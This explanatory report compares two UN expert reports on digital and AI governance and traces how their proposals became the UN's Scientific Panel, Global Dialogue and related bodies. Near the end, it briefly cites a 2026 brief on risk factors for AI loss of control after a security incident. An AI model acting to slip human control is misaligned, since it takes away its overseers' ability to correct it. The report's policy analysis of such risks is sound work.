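# "The Age of Digital Interdependence" (2019) and "Governing AI for Humanity" (2024) compared

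## What are the two reports, and how did the first lead to the second?

*The Age of Digital Interdependence* (2019) and *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) are reports by two expert groups that UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed to advise on the governance of new technology. The High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation (the 2019 Panel) wrote the first, which covers digital technology as a whole, from internet access and mobile money to cyberattacks and social media, with artificial intelligence (AI) as one topic among many. The High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body) wrote the second, which covers only AI. Two of the institutions the Advisory Body proposed, a scientific panel and a recurring policy dialogue, now exist in some form. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies lists the Advisory Body under "earlier work" in *Global Cooperation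 on AI Governance*.

UN documents use "multilateral" for work between governments and "multi-stakeholder" for work that also involves companies, civil society, academics and technical experts. A long-standing example of multi-stakeholder work is the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly UN meeting on internet policy that is open to all stakeholders but has no power to make decisions. Both expert groups were multi-stakeholder bodies inside a multilateral organisation. Both tied their proposals to the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), 17 goals that UN member states adopted in 2015 and aim to achieve by 2030.

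### The two groups

Guterres set up the 2019 Panel because he wanted industry, academia and civil society to work on digital problems alongside governments, as UN News reported in *UN makes 'declaration of digital interdependence'*. Its co-chairs were Melinda Gates, then co-chair of the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, and Jack Ma, then executive chairman of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The Advisory Body's co-chairs were Carme Artigas, who was Spain's state secretary for digitalisation and AI when she was appointed, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google.

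| | 2019 Panel | Advisory Body |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Propose ways to strengthen cooperation in the digital space | Analyse the international governance of AI and make recommendations |
| Start | July 2018 | 26 October 2023 |
| Reports | June 2019 | Interim: 21 December 2023; final: 19 September 2024 |
| Length of work | About 11 months | About 11 months |
| Co-chairs | Melinda Gates, Jack Ma | Carme Artigas, James Manyika |
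| Size | 20 members | 39 members from 33 countries |
| Funding | Donors | Donors |

Guterres chose the Advisory Body from over 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. It had 20 women and 19 men. Some held senior posts in the AI industry, including the chief technology officers of Sony and OpenAI and Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, according to Reuters in *United Nations creates advisory body to address AI governance* (2023). Others held public office, such as the United Arab Emirates' minister of state for AI, listed in the United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023).

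Members of both groups served in a personal capacity, so the Emirati minister and the OpenAI executive did not commit their government or company to anything by signing. Both reports are non-binding advice to the Secretary-General and the member states.

Neither group was unanimous. The 2019 Panel acknowledged differences among its members, and on the largest institutional question it offered three alternative models instead of choosing one. In a note at the front of its final report, the Advisory Body called the text "a majority consensus" and said its members did not have to endorse every point. The members affirmed their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous". In a project document for donors, *Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the UN had already listed a failure to reach timely consensus within the group as a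 possible risk with major impact.

According to the same document, the first grant, from a UN-run Digital Cooperation Fund, was $357,581. Of this, $264,263 paid to bring members to New York for a two-day meeting in December 2023, and much of the rest paid for help drafting the interim report. Donors also funded the small secretariat in the office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology that did the daily work.

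### Whom they consulted

The 2019 Panel held 125 engagement activities and received 167 written submissions. According to the United Nations' *High-Level-Panel for Digital Cooperation Launches Report & Recommendations*, its members and staff consulted more than 4,000 people from 104 states over nine months, including people from 203 companies and 188 think tanks and academic institutions. They also visited technology hubs in China, India, Israel, Kenya and Silicon Valley. The Panel admitted that the people it heard from were disproportionately male and Western.

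The Advisory Body reached fewer people and used different methods. It first published an interim report and asked for reactions, receiving more than 250 written submissions from over 150 organisations and 100 individuals. It also held "deep dives", online discussions of single subjects with invited specialists. The Advisory Body counted 18 of these, with more than 500 participants, although the annex to its report lists 19 between March and May 2024. Three were about peace and security, and there was one each on children, copyright and religion. About 350 experts answered a poll on AI risks, and about 120 answered a survey on opportunities. In all, more than 2,000 people took part, according to the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024).

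These totals are hard to compare, since a person at a public briefing and a specialist in a two-hour seminar each count as one. They also measure contact, not whose comments changed the text. The Advisory Body lists 47 meetings and visits in 2024 by region. Fifteen were in Europe, not counting two more under "Eastern Europe", seven in North America, three in Latin America and two in Africa. Some of the European entries were gatherings of international organisations with a worldwide membership, such as a UN commission in Geneva, so the list overstates the tilt toward Europe. Still, the Advisory Body did much of its consultation in places that already had a part in AI governance, even though it complained that most of the world had none.

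### What they recommended

"Digital cooperation" was the 2019 Panel's term for working together on the social, ethical, legal and economic effects of digital technology. It sorted its recommendations into five groups:

- An inclusive digital economy and society: affordable internet access for every adult by 2030, shared "digital public goods", and policies to include women and marginalised groups.
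- Human and institutional capacity: regional and global "help desks" to advise governments, civil society and companies.
- Human rights and human agency: a review of how human rights norms apply to digital technology, closer work between social media companies and rights experts, and AI systems whose decisions people can explain and answer for.
- Trust, security and stability: a global commitment on digital trust and security.
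- Global digital cooperation: a consultation on new international arrangements, with the three models as its starting point.

The Advisory Body made seven recommendations:

1. An international scientific panel on AI, to report on capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties.
2. A twice-yearly policy dialogue on AI governance at the UN.
3. An AI standards exchange, to keep a register of definitions and technical standards.
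4. A capacity development network of training and computing centres.
5. A global fund for AI, for countries that cannot otherwise obtain what they need to use it.
6. A global AI data framework, with common principles for training data.
7. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat, to support the other six.

Most of the 2019 proposals were aims, commitments or processes, while nearly all of the 2024 proposals were for something that somebody would have to set up and staff. This difference is clear from the proposals' titles.

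### The 2020 Roadmap

*The Age of Digital Interdependence* devoted only one recommendation to AI and did not ask for any AI body. The idea for such a body came out of the follow-up to the report. UN staff sent the report to member states and more than 300 organisations, received over 100 replies, and set up round tables of specialists to work through the recommendations. Guterres then responded with the *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation*, issued on 29 May 2020 (United Nations, 2020).

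The recommendation on AI had drawn hundreds of responses, and Guterres saw three shortcomings in other institutions' work on AI. Developing countries were largely absent from the main forums. More than 160 sets of AI principles existed, but no common platform brought them together. Public authorities also lacked the expertise to oversee AI or put it to good use. Four years later, the Advisory Body organised its diagnosis around gaps in representation, coordination and implementation. The first two gaps are the same as the first two shortcomings in the Roadmap.

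To deal with these problems, Guterres wrote that he intended to establish "a multi-stakeholder advisory body on global artificial intelligence cooperation". The Advisory Body rightly traces its origin to this passage, but the 2020 plan was for a different sort of body. Its members were to be member states, UN entities, companies, universities and civil society groups, whereas the Advisory Body consisted of individuals who represented nobody. Guterress plan set no end date and required no report, while the Advisory Body had a year and two deadlines. He thought the planned body could also serve as a forum where members would share good practice and exchange views on standards and compliance. The Advisory Body later included these functions in its recommendations, as the policy dialogue and the standards exchange.

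### Why it took three years

When Guterres launched the Advisory Body, he did not mention the 2020 proposal or explain the delay, so the reasons have to be inferred from the events in between. Part of the reason was staffing. The Roadmap had promised an Envoy on Technology, who was to carry out its plans, according to CADE's *UN Secretary General appoints the Envoy on Technology*. In January 2021 Guterres appointed Fabrizio Hochschild, the UN official who had coordinated the follow-up to the 2019 report. Within days he placed Hochschild on leave while investigators looked into complaints of harassment and abuse of authority, as Reuters reported in *UN chief puts technology envoy on leave over harassment inquiry* (2021). Hochschild denied wrongdoing.

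The inquiry dragged on, and Guterres apparently could not name a successor until it ended, according to PassBlue's *UN Signals That the Search for a New Tech Envoy May Be Underway* (2021). The office had an acting head, three other staff and a budget only to the end of 2021, funded mainly by European countries and foundations. The AI proposal still existed on paper, and an undated entry by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, describes the envoy's office as coordinating work on it. But such a small office, with temporary leadership and short-term funding, was poorly placed to assemble a global body from governments and companies.

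The staffing trouble accounts for the delay up to June 2022, when Guterres appointed Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian diplomat, as envoy, but not for the 16 months after that. ChatGPT is the likelier explanation for the eventual timing. OpenAI released it in November 2022, and it made AI a subject for heads of government. Guterres gave a similar reason. At the group's launch, he began with the past year's "extraordinary advance" in chatbots, voice cloning and image generators (United Nations, *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*). A year later, he recalled setting up the group "as generative artificial intelligence exploded in popularity" (United Nations, *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board's Report 'a Crucial Milestone'*). The boom also explains why the long-delayed proposal went from a call for candidates to a first meeting in about three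 months.

### The one person on both lists

Gill had also been executive director and co-lead of the 2019 Panel, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints Amandeep Singh Gill of India Envoy on Technology*, and the 2019 report lists him as an ex officio member, meaning he was a member because of his staff post. In 2024 he appears among the Advisory Body's 39 members. Its terms of reference provided for 38 members and a "member Secretary", who was presumably Gill, since his office housed the secretariat.

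No other name appears on both lists. None of the 20 members of the 2019 Panel returned, so any continuity came from Gill and the UN staff. The United Nations told donors in the 2023 project document that it had learned lessons from supporting the 2019 Panel, but it did not say what they were.

### From interim to final report

The Advisory Body had just over two months to produce a first report by the end of 2023. It published the interim version, also titled *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 21 December. The central proposal was a list of seven functions that international AI governance should perform, such as looking out for emerging risks and supporting collaboration on data, computing power and talent (United Nations, *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles*, 2023). The interim report also set out five guiding principles, including that governance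 should rest on the UN Charter and human rights law. The Advisory Body deliberately sought agreement on what needed doing before it debated institutions. It developed the seven recommendations in the second stage, after the consultations of early 2024.

Guterres wanted the results to feed into talks on the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology and AI that member states were negotiating for a UN summit in September 2024. The final report was due by 31 August but came out on 19 September, three days before heads of state adopted the compact on 22 September. Negotiators had already had the interim report for nine months, so any influence on the compact's text more likely came from that report and the briefings around it.

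## What did both reports say about participation and about countries that lack capacity?

Both groups wanted multi-stakeholder governance but left the final decisions to governments. The 2019 Panel wanted multilateralism "complemented by multi-stakeholderism". It reasoned that only governments can make laws, but that they need other stakeholders to help assess how digital technology is affecting societies and to develop shared norms and standards.

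The Advisory Body kept this idea and made "adaptive multi-stakeholder collaboration" part of the fourth of its five guiding principles. But it was more guarded about companies. Because a handful of AI developers had gained so much wealth and decision-making power, it asked how to involve stakeholders "without undermining the public interest" and warned against letting them capture the new institutions. In the policy dialogue it proposed, member states would lead one part of each session, and companies and civil society would contribute expertise in the other. It also expected civil society and scientists to hold governments and companies to their promises.

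The 2019 Panel mostly treated companies as partners that governments needed to include. The 2024 Advisory Body also wanted companies included, because a leading AI company often has more influence over how people use its systems than most countries acting alone. But it also saw that influence as a reason for caution.

### Who is left out

The 2019 Panel was mainly worried about marginalised groups and about small and developing countries. It said that technical and standard-setting bodies did too little to include them, and that the system was so complicated that anyone with a small budget struggled to get involved. Even those who were invited might lack the means to take part properly.

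In 2024 the excluded party was usually a state. The Advisory Body took seven AI initiatives from outside the UN and counted which governments had endorsed each one:

- the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries (2019)
- the G20 AI principles (2019)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- the Council of Europe's AI convention, counted by membership of the drafting group (2022–2024)
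- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the declaration of the Bletchley AI summit (2023)
- the ministerial statement of the Seoul AI summit (2024)

Of the UN's 193 member states, seven were party to all of these and 118 to none.

| UN regional group | Party to none of the seven | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 48 | 54 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 | 54 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 | 33 |
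| Eastern Europe | 1 | 23 |
| Western Europe and others | 0 | 29 |

The seven countries with a full score are the members of the G7: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. One of the sampled initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers, so a country outside the G7 had little chance of scoring seven out of seven.

The figure of 118 is more reliable, but it also depends on what the Advisory Body chose to count. The Advisory Body left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024. The General Assembly adopted the first of those resolutions unanimously, so including it would have reduced the 118 to zero. One reasonable defence of the omission is that the Advisory Body wanted to know whether anything outside the UN was global. Still, a UN group chose a sample in which the UN's own work could not lower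 the figure.

The count also excludes purely regional agreements and does not credit countries with initiatives they joined only through the European Union or the African Union. Some of the seven initiatives, such as the OECD principles and the Council of Europe convention, are open to countries that did not help to start them. The Advisory Body acknowledged this but said that such openness might not bring countries in fast enough. A count of endorsements also does not show whether a government that did not sign had been invited to. The Advisory Body noted that Brazil, China and Ireland signed at Bletchley but not at Seoul six months later.

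The regional pattern probably holds despite these objections. A larger limitation is that the count covers only governments. A country could sign all seven texts without giving a say to its women, rural poor and indigenous peoples, the groups the 2019 Panel had in mind. The Advisory Body also mentioned marginalised communities, and people who commented on its interim report pressed it to back inclusion with action, but its best-known statistic does not measure those communities' exclusion.

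### Company influence

Each group had a co-chair from a large technology company, Alibaba in 2019 and Google in 2024, so both groups were open to the objection that company leaders were helping to write advice on how to govern their own companies. The formal reply is that members served in a personal capacity, but this is rather weak because executives do not forget their company's interests when they join a panel. A better reply is that AI companies hold information that governments need and cannot easily get elsewhere.

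The 2024 report offers some evidence that companies did not capture the Advisory Body. The Body criticised "open-washing", in which companies call a model open while disclosing little about it. It also described the market in training data as "something of a 'wild west'" and suggested workshops on using competition law against concentrations of power. But none of its seven recommendations would bind companies. That may reflect the influence of members from companies, but it may equally reflect the position of member states, which had shown little interest in an expensive new organisation.

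Open participation also favours those who can afford to participate. A large company can send a specialist to every meeting in Geneva and New York, which a small country's ministry often cannot do. The Advisory Body's answer was to hold some meetings in the global South and to pay for training and equipment, so that more countries could take part effectively.

The 2024 report's own survey suggests that many experts would have put equipment first. About 70 experts rated 13 barriers that make it harder for poorer countries to benefit from AI. Poor technological infrastructure came top, closely followed by a lack of the computing power needed to train and run AI models. The lack of international governance and standards came last, though most respondents still thought it important.

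### Help desks and digital public goods

Capacity building means helping countries and institutions gain the skills, money, data and equipment to use and govern a technology. The 2019 Panel's main proposal for this, Recommendation 2, was to set up regional and global "help desks", which were also meant to make it easier to take part in international cooperation. The help desks would mainly have offered knowledge, so a government that knew what it wanted but could not pay for it would have gained little.

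In the United Nations' *Road map for Digital Cooperation* (2020), Guterres gave a reason to favour help desks. He wrote that much digital training was "supply-driven", meaning that providers taught what they had to offer, with too little regard for what a country needed. A help desk at least responds to a question somebody has asked. But he called the desks only "one potential solution", and the practical work had focused on training schemes instead. The ITU and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) were mapping existing schemes to find the gaps and planned to add a detailed assessment of needs, which was useful but did not give ministries anyone to contact with questions.

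In Recommendation 1B, which had a clearer result, the 2019 Panel proposed that a broad alliance, including the UN, create a platform for sharing digital public goods, along with pooled data sets and talent, in areas related to the SDGs. Digital public goods include open-source software, open data and open AI models that anyone can use and adapt. The United Nations gave the example of the 2014–2015 Ebola outbreak, when insights from shared data helped contain the virus in West Africa. Such goods existed, but they were hard to find and often did not suit local languages or infrastructure. Even a good open-source tool needed further investment before a country could use it widely.

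By May 2020 the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which brought together governments and other stakeholders, was working on the missing platform. A separate project, the Global Data Access Framework, was to handle the technical side of sharing data. UNDP later developed a standard for AI systems with the alliance, and the Advisory Body listed it among the UN system's documents on AI governance. Of the 2019 Panel's proposals on capacity, the platform came closest to what the Panel had asked for.

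### The three proposals of 2024

"Governing AI for Humanity" proposed a capacity development network of UN-affiliated centres, ideally with at least one or two in each region of the world. The centres would train officials and researchers, run "sandboxes" (controlled settings for trying out AI systems) and share computing power and training data. Expensive computers often sit idle and soon become outdated, so a researcher in one country might book time on a machine in another. The report compared this to a "distributed" version of CERN, the European physics laboratory whose members pool money and equipment. It acknowledged that it would be difficult to link different kinds of hardware and to schedule large jobs around urgent ones such as weather forecasts.

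"Governing AI for Humanity" illustrated unequal access to compute by stating that none of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large AI models was in a developing country. A footnote weakens this claim considerably. The figure comes from a general ranking of supercomputers, most of which lack the graphics processors that advanced AI needs, so the Advisory Body called it a "proxy indicator". The claim also seems to exclude China from the developing countries, since Chinese machines have long ranked high on that list, but an analysis of AI funding quoted elsewhere in the report counts China as one. The general point that compute is concentrated in a few countries does not depend on this statistic.

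The second proposal, a global fund for AI, would collect money and in-kind contributions and distribute them, partly through the network. Its aim was "to put a floor under the AI divide". The Advisory Body had in mind shared computers for training small and medium-sized models, such as ones that teach farmers in their own language, and good data sets in fields where nobody has a commercial reason to make them. It did not promise poor countries the kind of compute that even the richest companies struggle to obtain.

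The third proposal was a global AI data framework. Many people and places barely appear in the data from which AI systems learn. In health care, about half of the leading data sets came from a dozen organisations, ten of them in North America. The framework would set common definitions and principles for training data, including standards for recording where data came from. It would also encourage arrangements such as data trusts, in which trustees manage access to people's data on terms the owners set. It could produce model contracts instead of binding law, and it would create no new rights over data. These limits made the framework easier for governments to accept, but left a poor community with little leverage against a company that had already taken its data.

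### The money

The Advisory Body estimated the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, including in-kind contributions from companies, but did not show how it reached that estimate. The sum was less than 1 per cent of private investment in AI in 2023. It was also small compared with the cost of building models. The Advisory Body knew of a company in the global South that spent $70 million on a single three-month training run, and the lower figure would pay for five such runs.

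For comparison, "Governing AI for Humanity" described the UN's Joint SDG Fund, which pools donations for development work. The fund had opened a stream for digital transformation in 2023 and paid for one project, with $250,000 split equally between the ITU and UNDP. The low end of the Advisory Body's estimate is 1,400 times that amount.

This comparison makes the gap look somewhat wider than it was. AI was never the Joint SDG Fund's main purpose, and by the end of 2022 the World Bank's Digital Development Partnership had invested $10.7 billion in more than 80 countries, focusing on broadband, digital public infrastructure and data. The Advisory Body claimed that no global fund had both the scale and the mandate to build AI capacity, which is consistent with these figures. It is more worrying that companies had given the Joint SDG Fund $83,155 since 2017, and nothing in 2023, because the proposed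 fund would also depend on voluntary gifts, some of them from companies.

### What became of the 2024 proposals

The data framework has made the least progress. The Global Digital Compact asked a UN commission to set up a working group on data governance, but the group covers data in general rather than AI training data specifically.

The network has made more progress. By July 2026, more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for the UN-supported Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. This resembles the linked centres proposed in 2024. Nominating a centre is easy, but countries may be less willing to let outsiders use their computers.

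Member states adopted the compact without creating the fund. They instead asked Guterres for "innovative voluntary financing options" that took the Advisory Body's idea into account, according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*. He replied in July 2025 with the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*, which sorted countries into five tiers of "AI maturity". Countries in the bottom tier have unreliable electricity and internet connections, little data and few experts. In 2024, 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy, compared with 59 per cent of all member states.

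Guterres proposed a Global Fund for AI with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion. Over two to four years, it would give a first group of these countries a minimum of skills, compute, data and models. That is $250 million to $1.5 billion a year, a range that includes the Advisory Body's estimate. He argued that other pledges would not fill the gap. An African summit had resolved to set up a $60 billion AI fund, but even if that money reached all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might get nothing. Several recent announcements also did not identify a source of funding.

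Guterres's own plan had the same difficulty. One suggestion was that large technology platforms donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. The United Nations cited as a precedent the charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006. But governments impose that charge on passengers, while companies could stop donating at any time. Guterres also addressed the worry about capture again. Donors, UN bodies and representatives of recipient countries would sit on the fund's steering committee, and an advisory group would hear from smaller donors and civil society "without undue preponderance of commercial interests".

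Soon after submitting the report, Guterres said he would begin consultations on setting up the fund, according to the United Nations. In February 2026 he repeated the appeal at an AI summit in New Delhi, saying that the future of AI could not be "left to the whims of a few billionaires" (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). He now sought $3 billion, the top of the earlier range. According to United Nations in India, he described this as less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue, which would require the company to take in more than $300 billion a year.

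The UN's existing Digital Cooperation Fund (2026) has a funding window for AI, but it serves a different purpose from the Global Fund for AI. The Digital Cooperation Fund helped pay for the Advisory Body and now uses the window to support the new Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue. In mid-2026, nearly two years after the Advisory Body's report, Guterres promised to present recommendations for the Global Fund for AI "soon", according to The Eastleigh Voice. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will probably have to raise the money.

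## How did the proposed institutions change, and which were built?

Both groups thought the institutions dealing with digital technology were too scattered. The 2019 Panel could not agree on a remedy, so it described three alternative "architectures", meaning sets of bodies and the links between them. The Advisory Body proposed a single design in 2024. Governments have since built its two central parts, though with less frequent meetings and a narrower remit than the Advisory Body wanted.

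### The three models of 2019

IGF Plus, the most cautious model, would have kept the Internet Governance Forum and added what it lacked. Too few governments and companies took part, especially from small and developing countries, and the forum seldom produced anything a government could act on. Under IGF Plus, anyone who saw a gap in regulation could bring it to a "policy incubator". The incubator would first check whether a rule already covered the problem. If none did, it would gather interested governments, companies and civil society groups to draft a proposal, and send the draft to a body with the power to adopt it. An observatory would follow trends, look out for emerging issues and direct governments that needed help to the right organisation.

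Distributed co-governance imitated the way engineers run the internet. The Internet Engineering Task Force, for example, writes voluntary technical standards in open groups that form around a problem. The 2019 Panel suggested extending this method to social and economic questions. People with an interest in a problem would form a "digital cooperation network" and write a voluntary norm, which governments could turn into law. A loose "network of networks" would link the groups, hold an annual forum and run a "research cooperative". The networks might have produced norms quickly, since they would not have had to enforce them. But, like other open forums, they would have favoured large companies.

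The Digital Commons Architecture drew on treaties about the sea and outer space, under which states treat certain areas as common to all. Each issue would have its own track, led by a UN agency, an industry or academic consortium, or another willing organisation. Participants from the tracks would meet once a year to compare lessons and pass them to bodies that could write guidelines or binding rules. A small UN secretariat would keep the tracks in touch.

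None of these models included a body with power over governments or companies. They differed mainly in who would start the work: an existing UN forum, whoever chose to take part, or a lead organisation for each issue.

### What happened to the three models

One of the eight round tables that followed the 2019 report dealt with the proposed architectures, according to Digital Watch's *The UN High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation*. The IGF also consulted its community about IGF Plus, as it announced in its *Report of the UN Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*. IGF Plus attracted the most support, unsurprisingly, since it was the only model that built on an existing meeting.

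UN officials and member states then strengthened the IGF piecemeal, but nobody built the other two models. In 2022 Guterres appointed a Leadership Panel to give the IGF more political weight. Its first chair was Vint Cerf, an internet pioneer who had sat on the 2019 Panel, and its vice-chair was the journalist Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the Scientific Panel. Volunteers in the IGF's "policy networks" write recommendations on subjects including AI, which is the closest it has come to a policy incubator. In December 2025 the General Assembly made the IGF a permanent UN forum after two decades of temporary mandates, but the forum still has no power to make decisions.

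The 2019 Panel's recommendation on architecture also mentioned in passing that the Panel "understood" Guterres might appoint a Technology Envoy. It suggested that the UN mark its 75th anniversary in 2020 with a "Global Commitment for Digital Cooperation". The nearest equivalent, the Global Digital Compact, came in 2024.

### The 2024 design

The Advisory Body wanted a Scientific Panel of 30 to 50 volunteers from different disciplines, initially for three to five years. They would assess existing research, but not necessarily do their own. They would publish a yearly report on what AI can do and what remains uncertain, quarterly digests on uses of AI for the SDGs, and further reports when new risks or gaps in governance appeared. The Advisory Body hoped the UN could offer a "safe harbour" where researchers from rival countries and companies would exchange ideas. One early task it had in mind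 for the panel was to help settle what counts as an "open" AI model.

The policy dialogue would meet twice a year alongside existing UN meetings, perhaps with one session focusing more on opportunities and the other on risks. Governments would compare their rules and discuss the Scientific Panel's reports. They would also voluntarily report AI incidents that had stretched or overwhelmed their agencies. These incident reports could warn other countries in time to prepare. But governments have good reasons not to report incidents that embarrassed them or exposed a weakness, so a voluntary system would probably miss some of the most useful cases.

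The standards exchange was a response to the growing number of inconsistent AI standards. By the Advisory Body's count, the number from the main international standards bodies rose from 3 in 2018 to 117 in mid-2024. These bodies had no agreed definitions of words such as "fairness", "safety" and "transparency", so a product could meet one body's standard for fairness and fail another's. The exchange would keep a register of existing standards, debate their quality and point out what was missing, but the Advisory Body did not want the UN to write more of them.

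Finally, the AI office would advise the Secretary-General and support the other bodies. The UN also needed such an office for its own work, because no one in the UN or in national governments had an overview of AI governance. In a survey of 57 UN bodies in early 2024, the 44 that replied reported 50 documents on the subject between them. The Advisory Body attributed part of this fragmentation to national governments, where education ministries deal with UNESCO and telecommunications ministries with the ITU.

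Several of the bodies proposed in "Governing AI for Humanity" had rough forerunners in "The Age of Digital Interdependence". The 2019 report's observatory and research cooperative would have done some of the Scientific Panel's work, its annual forum resembles the policy dialogue, and its Technology Envoy's office could house the functions of an AI office. But the 2019 report spread most of these functions across competing models covering all digital technology. "Governing AI for Humanity" put them into one plan for AI, with membership numbers and a timetable.

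### Why not copy the IPCC?

The Advisory Body cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, as a precedent for the Scientific Panel, along with scientific bodies on atomic radiation, biodiversity and Antarctica. It wanted the Scientific Panel's findings to inform the policy dialogue much as IPCC reports inform the UN's yearly climate conference. But it advised against copying any of these bodies, because none was "perfectly suited to assessing AI technology".

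The Advisory Body did not explain what was unsuitable, but speed is an obvious difficulty. A full IPCC assessment takes five to seven years, so one begun when OpenAI released ChatGPT would still be unfinished. Access to research is another difficulty, because climate scientists mostly publish their data and methods, while much of the leading AI research has moved into companies that can keep their results private.

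Governments approve the summaries of IPCC reports line by line. This is slow and sometimes weakens the wording, but a government that has approved a sentence cannot easily disown it later. The Scientific Panel's reports need no such approval, so the panel can work faster and more independently, but governments can ignore it more easily. Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the relation between scientific credibility and political legitimacy as "a fragile equilibrium" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

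### From the compact to resolution 79/325

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN member states agreed to establish a scientific panel on AI and to start a global dialogue on AI governance. They left most of the details to later negotiations. Spain and Costa Rica led those negotiations, which ended in August 2025.

Negotiators broadened the exclusion of military AI. A draft that the UN circulated in June 2025 excluded military uses from the resolution itself. The July draft extended the exclusion to the activities of both new bodies, and the final text kept this wording. The Advisory Body had been less strict. It wanted its proposed AI office to focus on civilian uses but suggested that the UN's disarmament office might contribute to the policy dialogue on military systems. The exclusion will be hard to maintain, because soldiers and civilians can use the same general-purpose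 model.

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote on 26 August 2025. The Scientific Panel's yearly report must be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", so its members can describe the likely effects of a policy but should not tell governments to adopt it. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

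The Assembly can adopt a text by consensus even when some states have serious doubts, so the consensus is rather weak evidence of the "broad support" that *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) took it to show. According to the UN's record of the meeting, the Group of 77, which speaks for developing countries, said it had shown "considerable flexibility" in the talks and warned other states not to mistake this for giving up its demands on capacity building. *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* (Mishra and Manger, 2025) praised the ambition of the two bodies, but its title suggests that reaching agreement was the easier stage.

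The Technology Envoy's office became the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies at the start of 2025, still under Amandeep Singh Gill and still responsible for digital technology in general. Member states did not create a separate AI office, so the result is closer to the envoy proposed in 2019 than to the dedicated office proposed in 2024. In Resolution 79/325, they asked the Secretary-General to support the two new bodies "within existing resources and mandates", supplemented by voluntary donations.

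The standards exchange also took a looser form. The ITU and two other international standards bodies opened a shared database of AI standards in July 2025 and held a summit in Seoul that December. These provide the register and meeting the Advisory Body wanted, but agreeing on what "fairness" means will take longer.

### The vote on the members

The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's technology office reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the Scientific Panel's 40 seats, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* records that Guterres announced his choices on 4 February 2026. Governments then had eight days to examine the list before the General Assembly considered it.

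The United States then asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against, according to the UN's account. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. Many American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia.

Ukraine supported the Scientific Panel but objected to Russia's Andrei Neznamov, an expert on AI regulation whom it accused of close links to Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank. Because the Assembly voted on the whole list at once, Ukraine could not reject him without withholding support from the other 39 people. The United Kingdom asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. This would help readers judge whether cautious wording in a report reflected weak evidence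 or disagreement among the members.

The United States and China each have two members, the most any country may have. Ressa, who is from the Philippines, co-chairs the group with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist. The members come from academia, companies, civil society, government and international organisations, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington.

### The first reports and the first Dialogue

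The Scientific Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and released a preliminary report four months later, on 1 July. The report covers seven areas, including the science of AI, its economic effects, culture and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The members acknowledged that policymakers need scientific evidence, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear.

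The first Global Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. About 1,500 delegates attended, according to the Chinese business news site 每经网's *首届全球人工智能治理对话在日内瓦举行* (2026). The organisers chose four priorities: the opportunities and effects of AI, capacity building, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and human oversight. Members of the Scientific Panel presented their report. Participants called for a move from abstract ethics to practical measures, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Two days left them little time to agree on such measures, since five minutes for each member state would have taken 16 hours.

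In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, about a security incident that summer, and announced it in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief closely matches the ad hoc reports on new risks that the Advisory Body had proposed. It also partly fills a gap in resolution 79/325, which does not mention governments sharing incidents at the Global Dialogue.

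| | Advisory Body's proposal (2024) | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of Scientific Panel | 30–50 members | 40 members |
| Appointment | Mix of government nominations and self-nominations, as for the Advisory Body | Open call; the Secretary-General recommends and the General Assembly appoints |
| Mandate of Scientific Panel | Survey AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties | Assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, without prescribing policy |
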